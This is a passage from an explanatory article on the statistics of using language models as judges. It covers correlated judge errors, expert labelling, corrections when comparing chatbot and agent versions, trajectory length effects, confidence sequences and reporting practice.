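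A simple test would have missed this, because the judges were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong. An evaluator could conclude that the stricter prompt had removed the bias without making the judges less accurate, then find no difference between two systems when one was noticeably better.

The prompt put correctness first and both answers were correct, so the fault lies largely in a criterion that no longer mentioned completeness. Zhao and colleagues got much better results by splitting the work between two calls to the model. The first restated each answer in a standard form that removed the citation formatting and noted any gaps in the support, and the second compared the restated versions. The judges then preferred the complete answer at least 96.5% of the time, at more than five times the price. Noting the gaps is part of the judging, so the gain doesn't come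 only from removing the citation formatting.

An instruction can also increase the bias it is meant to remove. When the researchers told Haiku that addressing somebody is not toxic in itself, its distortion of the depth trend rose from 1.24 to about 1.50 points per level. Adding eight labelled examples to the prompt slightly improved Haiku's agreement with the crowd but also increased the distortion. A model with a corrective prompt is in effect a new judge, so the evaluator has to test it on pairs that really differ as well as on pairs that should tie.

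### Why judges that agree are not independent witnesses

Taking a majority vote among several judges would work well if they made different mistakes. Suppose the company had three judges with the error rates in the day-and-night example, and their mistakes were independent within each period. A majority vote would give 5.0% for daytime and 5.8% for night, reducing the false gap from 3.8 points to 0.9. If all three raised false alarms on the same conversations and missed the same cases, the gap would stay at 3.8 points, and their agreement would make it look more credible.

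A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a panel. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of c, averaging their scores reduces the error about as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

k / [1 + (k − 1) × c]

With seven judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.75 judges. Adding more could never raise it above 2.

The evidence suggests that shared errors are common. Yue tested seven language models from six developers: Anthropic, Alibaba, Google, Meta, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI. Even when they flagged as many comments as the crowd did, all seven over-flagged comments that used words like "you" or "your". Each was between 3.3 and 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four such words as one with none. On the same comments, the crowd's labels showed toxicity falling by 0.16 points per reply level. Six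 of the seven models' labels showed it rising, though four of the rises were tiny, so a majority vote of the models would have got the direction of the trend wrong.

Other studies suggest the same. In the Rwandan study, LLM judges agreed with each other more than with doctors, and combining the judges barely helped. When Rahman and colleagues used a second model to look for the first one's labelling mistakes, it made the same mistake 95% of the time.

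Agreement shows only that the judges respond to the item in the same way, which may be because they learned from similar text.

### Expert labels within each group

To find out whether a difference between groups is real, the evaluator needs experts to label a random sample of items from each group. If possible, the experts shouldn't know which group an item belongs to, because their errors may also vary between groups.

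In the day-and-night example, experts could do a quick check by reading 100 random flagged conversations from each period. About 70 of the daytime flags would be correct, but only about 44 of the night-time ones. Multiplying these shares by the raw flag rates gives 4.5% for both periods (0.70 × 6.4% and 0.44 × 10.2%), so the apparent difference among flagged conversations disappears. The judge could still miss more real cases in one period than in the other, so the experts need to read unflagged conversations as well.

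With 500 labeled conversations from each period, chosen without regard to the judge's verdicts, the margin of error for the difference would be about ±2.7 points, small enough to reject the judge's 3.8-point difference. If each 500 were instead split into 100 flagged and 400 unflagged conversations, each weighted by the number of conversations it represents, the margin would be about ±1.5 points. That figure is a bit too small because it depends on only about two cases the judge missed in each period.

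When the feature is a scale, such as reply depth, the labels have to cover the whole scale. Yue developed a design that samples comments at random, giving higher probability to those that affect the trend most and whose labels are hardest to predict. In simulations on the news comments, 1,000 human labels gave a typical margin of ±0.54 points per reply level, narrow enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93. With 8,000 labels the margin was ±0.16, still too wide to distinguish the crowd's slight fall of 0.12 from no trend.

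A small set of human labels can also miss real differences. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, using 100 human labels alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30–38% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. But 100 labels were often too few to detect a real difference, and even with 1,000 human labels, about 20% of conclusions were wrong.

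## Reusing a tested judge on new models, agents and later data

A new version of a chatbot is also a new group, and the judge may make different errors on it. Suppose the company's updated chatbot writes longer, warmer replies. The true rate of harm stays at 1%, but the judge now wrongly flags 4% of harmless conversations instead of 3%. The share of all conversations it flags rises from 3.87% to 4.86%. Correcting that share with the old error rates gives (0.0486 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87, or 2.1%, so the company would conclude that the update had roughly doubled the rate of harm.

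New expert labels for every version would prevent this, but they are expensive, so people want to test a judge once and reuse the result. Whether the result still applies depends on what has changed since the test.

### What has to stay the same

A judge's measured error rates apply to one model with one prompt, and even the way a program sends items to the model can affect the results. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested one judge, Haiku, on the same items and prompts through a direct connection and through an agent program that sent the items in batches of fifty. For coherence judgments, Haiku's consistency across identical repeats was 0.998 through the direct connection and 0.684 through the agent program.

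Changing a judge's underlying model can reverse the kind of error it makes. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on 931 human-labelled runs by phone-operating agents. On the hardest runs, a judge using one model mostly failed to recognise successes, while a judge using another mostly accepted failures as successes.

Changes to the judge are the easiest to handle, because the evaluator can run the new judge on the old labelled items and recalculate its error rates without new human labels.

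The criterion has to stay the same too, because error rates measured against one criterion don't apply to another. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared two customer-service agents on tau-bench, which scores an agent by whether it leaves a database in the correct state. One judge reversed a nine-point gap between the agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark doesn't score, though the habit may have been a real fault.

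The hardest condition to check is that the new conversations are as difficult to judge as the old ones. On average, harmful conversations must be as easy to recognise as before, and harmless ones no more likely to be mistaken for harmful ones.

Some evaluators monitor a judge by rerunning it on a fixed set of labelled items. This detects changes in the judge, but, as Li points out, it can't detect errors caused by a new system's outputs, because the set contains none of those outputs. In the company's example, the judge would do equally well on the old set before and after the update.

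### How a shared correction can make a comparison worse

Fiedler tested the effect of applying one correction to two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam set. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. Here are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge.

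| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 points |
| Judge's sensitivity | 75% | 99% | |
| Judge's specificity | 35% | 40% | |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Raw judge rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 points |

(The estimates are medians from repeated resampling, so the leads don't always match the other columns exactly.)

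The judge rejected a quarter of Gemma's sound reasoning but almost none of Qwen's, so Gemma, the better model, scored lower. The shared correction then made the gap much larger. The 95% interval for the gap ran from −49.3 to −19.4 points, so an evaluator would have been confident that Gemma was worse.

If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, they shrink a real gap to J times its size, so a shared correction divides the raw gap by J. Here that gives −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33 points. As long as J is positive, this correction can only enlarge the gap and can't change which model is ahead, even if the raw gap favors the wrong one.

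Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to be useful. Weighted prediction-powered inference with the same labels put Gemma ahead by 14.2 points, but its interval of 9.0 to 19.5 missed the true lead. Much of that error may be due to chance in which questions were labelled. With a J of 0.09, Fiedler's formula gives the judge's scores for Gemma a weight of only about 0.08, so Gemma's estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled third of the 717 questions, and the study used only one such split.

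Fiedler recommends checking for this problem in advance by estimating J for each model and seeing whether the difference is close to zero. In biology the difference was −0.29 (interval −0.46 to −0.13), which was a clear warning. In maths the interval included zero, so the check did not reveal a problem, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6) when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

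Comparing only J between models can also miss a problem, because J adds sensitivity and specificity together. If a judge is more lenient to one model, its sensitivity will be higher and its specificity lower for that model, and these differences can partly or wholly cancel in J. This happened in engineering, where Mistral Large's sensitivity was 71% for Gemma and 65% for Qwen, but its specificity was 64% for Gemma and 80% for Qwen. The interval for the difference in J included zero, although the difference in specificity was clear. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points, when its true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately as well as J.

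### When a better model gets a lower score

A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own can distort a ranking even more. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks only those extra correct answers wrong, because they are the only ones that differ from its own. Model A therefore scores 95 instead of 85, and model B scores 85 instead of 95.

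Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens with yes-or-no questions if every evaluated model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. Real models rarely meet that condition exactly, and questions with more options weaken the effect. Llama 3 70B was 79% accurate as a judge, but when it judged the ten best models on MMLU in July 2024, it badly scrambled their ranking without fully reversing it.

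A judge with high agreement can still rank two models in the wrong order, because it can overstate or understate each model's score by as much as its disagreement rate. If a judge agrees with the truth 97% of the time on every model, each score can be off by up to three points, so the ranking of two models is certain to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than six points.

That is the worst case, and rankings often stay the same. *WorldBench* (2026) used a judge for two of its seven automatic checks on multilingual agents. The researchers reran those checks with three different judges and compared them with human labels on 400 items. The agents' ranking was the same every time. A judge that decides only part of the score is less likely to change the ranking, especially when the systems' scores are far apart.

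### Agents and their trajectories

Evaluators judge an agent by its *trajectory*, the full record of its actions, tool calls and outputs. Trajectories vary much more than answers to exam questions. One agent may finish a task in five steps and another in fifty, and a judge can easily lose track of the longer trajectory.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a public collection of web-agent trajectories with expert labels. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of trajectories but only 18–48% in the longest third. The paper neither names nor reruns the analysis, so the figures need confirming. Long trajectories also often involve harder tasks, so length may not be the cause of the drop.

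Judges can also be less accurate on long trajectories. In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), accuracy was fairly stable on trajectories under 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. Accuracy fell fastest for judges that compared two trajectories at once, probably because their input was twice as long.

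An invented example shows how this can make a shared correction inaccurate. Two agents both succeed on 60% of tasks. The judge recognises 88% of successes on short trajectories and 40% on long ones, and accepts 10% of failures at either length. Short trajectories make up 90% of agent A's successes but only 30% of agent B's, so the judge's sensitivity is 83% for A and 54% for B. An evaluator who corrects both agents' scores with A's error rates gets the right success rate for A, 60%, but estimates B's at 36%.

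The judge in this example has no information about which agent it is judging and treats equally long trajectories alike, so hiding the agents' names wouldn't help. Running the judge three times and taking the majority verdict would make the problem slightly worse. If the runs were independent, sensitivity would rise to 96% on short trajectories but fall to 35% on long ones, and B's corrected rate would drop to 35%.

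Ameur and colleagues tested such a correction on four partly simulated agents. Even with the judge's exact average error rates, it was off by as much as 24.5 points for one agent, and it never recovered the full ranking in 250 runs. The bias stayed below 0.3 points when they instead used the doubly robust estimator to combine the judge's scores with human labels for a random sample of each agent's trajectories.

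Another possible remedy is to measure the judge's errors separately for each kind of trajectory, but this requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided simulated trajectories into 48 kinds by length, task and use of tools. With 600 labels, only 21% of the trajectories to be judged were of a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, the share rose to 80%, but the corrected rates were off by 7.7 points on average. Labelling a random 12% of the new trajectories reduced the average error to about 2 points. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many trajectories that 12% represents, so their results don't establish which approach needs fewer labels.

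### Comparing an agent with its previous version

Most of the evidence on real agents comes from Li, who studied 35 coding agents built on the same simple program but with different models or settings. Each agent tried to fix 250 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs tests to decide whether a fix works. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) saw the problem and the proposed code change, but not the test results.

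The judges wrongly accepted a larger share of failed fixes from better agents. GPT-6 Sol's acceptance rate ranged from 2% of one agent's failed fixes to 69% of another's. Across the 35 agents, the correlation between an agent's success rate and how often the judges accepted its failures on the same problems averaged 0.82. Li later found the same pattern in eight agents built on a different program, though on the same 250 problems.

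Some of these failures may be successes, because a correct fix can fail a flawed test. Strong agents fail less often, so such cases would make up a larger share of their failures, which could explain part of the pattern. Independent human review of the code is still pending. The web agents in AgentRewardBench, which have expert labels, show a similar tendency, but four agents are too few to establish it.

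The 35 agents included 20 pairs of successive versions. Measuring the difference between the old and new versions with the judges' raw scores gave an average error of 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with error rates from the old one increased the average error to 19.5 points.

The correction did so badly because it removed one of two errors that had partly cancelled each other out. Suppose an old agent succeeds on 60% of tasks and a new one on 64%. The judge recognises 90% of both agents' successes, but wrongly accepts 50% of the old agent's failures and 55% of the new one's. The raw rates are 74.0% and 77.4%. This gap of 3.4 points is close to the true 4 because the judge's extra leniency towards the new agent offsets most of the shrinkage caused by its other errors. Correcting the new agent's raw rate with the judge's error rates on the old agent gives (0.774 − 0.50) / 0.40,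 or 68.5%. That is 8.5 points above the old agent's true rate, more than double the true gap.

The raw judge scores in this study ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, and none of the 60 version comparisons (20 pairs for each of three judges) produced a statistically significant result in the wrong direction. But in eight comparisons, the judge's interval indicated an improvement that the tests couldn't establish, so a developer relying on the judge would have been too confident about those releases.

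Judges' errors can also follow different patterns on different kinds of work. On web tasks, judges were more likely to accept a failed attempt if other agents had solved the same task. Li predicted the same pattern for coding but found the opposite. The false acceptance rate was about 40 to 50 points lower on problems that every other agent had solved than on problems that no other agent had solved.

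The safest way to compare two versions is to have people check the outputs of both on the same randomly chosen tasks. If both versions succeed about 60% of the time and their results have a correlation of 0.6, checking 80 shared tasks gives a margin of error of about ±10 points on the difference, compared with ±15 if each version has its own 80 tasks. Adding the judge's scores helps little. In Li's coding data, they narrowed the interval from 80 labelled tasks by only 5%, partly because using the same tasks had already removed much of the random variation that the scores could have accounted for.

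### Checking the results as they arrive

A company that runs a judge every day will want to check the corrected rate every day. An ordinary 95% interval is designed for one check at a time chosen in advance. The estimate fluctuates around the true rate as labels arrive, so each extra check adds another chance that the interval will miss the true rate.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of 3,000 trajectories and recalculated the interval after each trajectory. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate every time in only 53.5% of the streams. A *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals designed to contain the true rate every time with at least 95% probability, did so in 99.5% of them.

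The construction is easiest to understand as gambling. Choose a candidate rate, such as 2%, and imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets that it is wrong. After each item, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (item's contribution − candidate rate)

The contribution comes from the doubly robust estimator, and λ is the size of the bet, small enough that the gambler can never go broke. If the true rate is 2%, the contributions average 2% and the gambler makes no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching £20 is then at most one in 20. If the money reaches £20, the evaluator rules out 2%. At each moment, the confidence sequence consists of all the rates against which the gambler has less than £20. In practice, the gambler bets half the stake that the true rate is higher than the candidate and half that it is lower.

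This protection makes the intervals wider. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, simulated 10,000 items with about a fifth sent to people. Their confidence sequence ended about 5.4 points wide, while an ordinary interval calculated once at the end was 3.4 points wide. An evaluator who will check the results only once should use the ordinary interval.

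The guarantee also requires the true rate to stay the same throughout. It holds for one unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks, but not for an agent updated halfway through, a mixture of agents, or groups of related tasks. If the company updates its chatbot in March, it should start a new sequence for the new version. Even without an update, the rate may change because different people start using the chatbot or users bring different problems. A confidence sequence that assumes a constant rate is therefore a poor way to show that the rate stayed constant. To check that, the company needs to compare random samples from separate periods.

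*Adaptive auditing* uses the labels collected so far to choose which items people check next. It favors items whose human labels are hard to predict, but gives every item some chance of review. Gao and colleagues tried this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. Their method needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to 10 points, while the best competing method, which was also adaptive, needed about 1,100.

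Much of that saving may come from better use of the judges' scores rather than from the choice of items. In their simulation, the learned audit rule needed only about 10% fewer labels than random auditing. Sending people the items on which several judges disagreed worked markedly worse than random auditing. Disagreement between judges helps find mistakes in individual high-stakes cases, but it can be a poor guide to which items people should label to improve an estimated rate. Sampling by the judge's verdict can still save far more labels when the harm is rare.

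### What to report and when to validate again

A reader can't tell whether a judge's error rates carried over unless the report explains where they came from. Drawing largely on Fiedler's checklist, an evaluator should state:

- whether the published rate is a raw judge rate or a corrected one, and which correction was used
- which system's outputs the experts labelled, how many and when
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system, with intervals
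- for comparisons, how much these differ between the systems
- which sources of uncertainty the intervals include, such as the choice of items, the labelled sample and repeated runs of the judge.

The last item matters when several tasks or conversations come from the same source. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good coding agents on 400 tasks from 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between agents in 19% of simulations. Accounting for the shared projects reduced this to 3.5%. The company would have the same problem if a few heavy users supplied many of its conversations.

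If the error rates are high or differ a lot between systems, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than choosing the correction that gives the most favourable answer. The company might then report that harmful cases exist in both versions, without claiming that either has fewer.

How much validation to repeat depends on what has changed.

| What changed | What the evaluator can reuse | What to do next |
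|---|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or connection | The expert labels | Run the new judge on the labelled items and recalculate its error rates |
| The criterion | The items, but not their labels | Have experts relabel the items, then test the judge again |
| The chatbot or agent | The old labelled items, but only to check that the judge hasn't changed | Have experts label a random sample of the new outputs |
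| The users, topics or period | The same | Have experts label a random sample from the new period |
| Only the base rate | The judge's sensitivity and specificity | Apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to the new raw rate |

The approach in the last row needs no new labels, but you can't conclude from a change in the raw judge rate that only the base rate has changed, because a change in the judge's errors could produce the same figure.

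When changes are gradual, there is no obvious date to validate again, so the company could validate a little each week. If experts read ten random flagged conversations and 50 random unflagged ones each week, they would read 130 flagged conversations in a quarter. That is enough to estimate what share of flags are correct to within about 7 percentage points, so they could notice a fall from 23% to 10%, but not to 20%. The 650 unflagged conversations would probably include one missed case or none, so a fall in sensitivity could go unnoticed for much longer.
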